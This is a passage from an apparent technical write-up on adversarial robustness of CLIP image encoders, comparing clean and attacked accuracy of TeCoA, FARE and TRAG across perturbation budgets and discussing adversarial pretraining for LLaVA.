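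Adding the adapter to an already robust network raised AutoAttack accuracy from 67.9% to 72.2% when the attack had full access. The adapter is a variational autoencoder, which normally uses random sampling. If the sampling stays on at test time, the gain should be confirmed with an attack that averages over it.

### The remaining accuracy cost

In Cui and colleagues' results on ViT-B/32, clean accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. Each row uses the same budget for training and testing, and each cell lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, both averaged over 16 datasets. The original CLIP has 65.6% clean accuracy.

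| Budget | TeCoA (%) | FARE (%) | TRAG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.3 / 38.4 | 61.9 / 38.7 | 63.7 / 44.4 |
| 2/255 | 49.2 / 26.3 | 57.1 / 29.3 | 59.6 / 35.1 |
| 4/255 | 37.5 / 14.0 | 47.7 / 17.9 | 54.6 / 22.2 |

At 4/255, TRAG still loses 11 points of clean accuracy, and attacks succeed on most images. The averages also understate the loss in clean accuracy because they include ImageNet, where TRAG trains on the labels and clean accuracy rises from 61.9% to 71.2%. On the other 15 datasets, the average loss at 2/255 is 7.0 points rather than 6.0.

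At 2/255, TRAG lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 but by 21 points on each of Food-101 and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. FARE and TeCoA lower it even more on EuroSAT, so fine-tuning on ImageNet seems to damage features for images unlike ImageNet's, even when the training loss uses no labels.

Adversarial training during pretraining may avoid much of this loss in clean performance. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) takes this approach because short fine-tuning on ImageNet caused large drops in performance on clean images. In Malik and colleagues' tests, LLaVA scored 122.7 on COCO captions with clean images when it used the larger AdvXLCLIP-H, compared with 121.3 when it used the original CLIP. With AdvXLCLIP-H, LLaVA scored 57.2 under the ensemble attack at 8/255.
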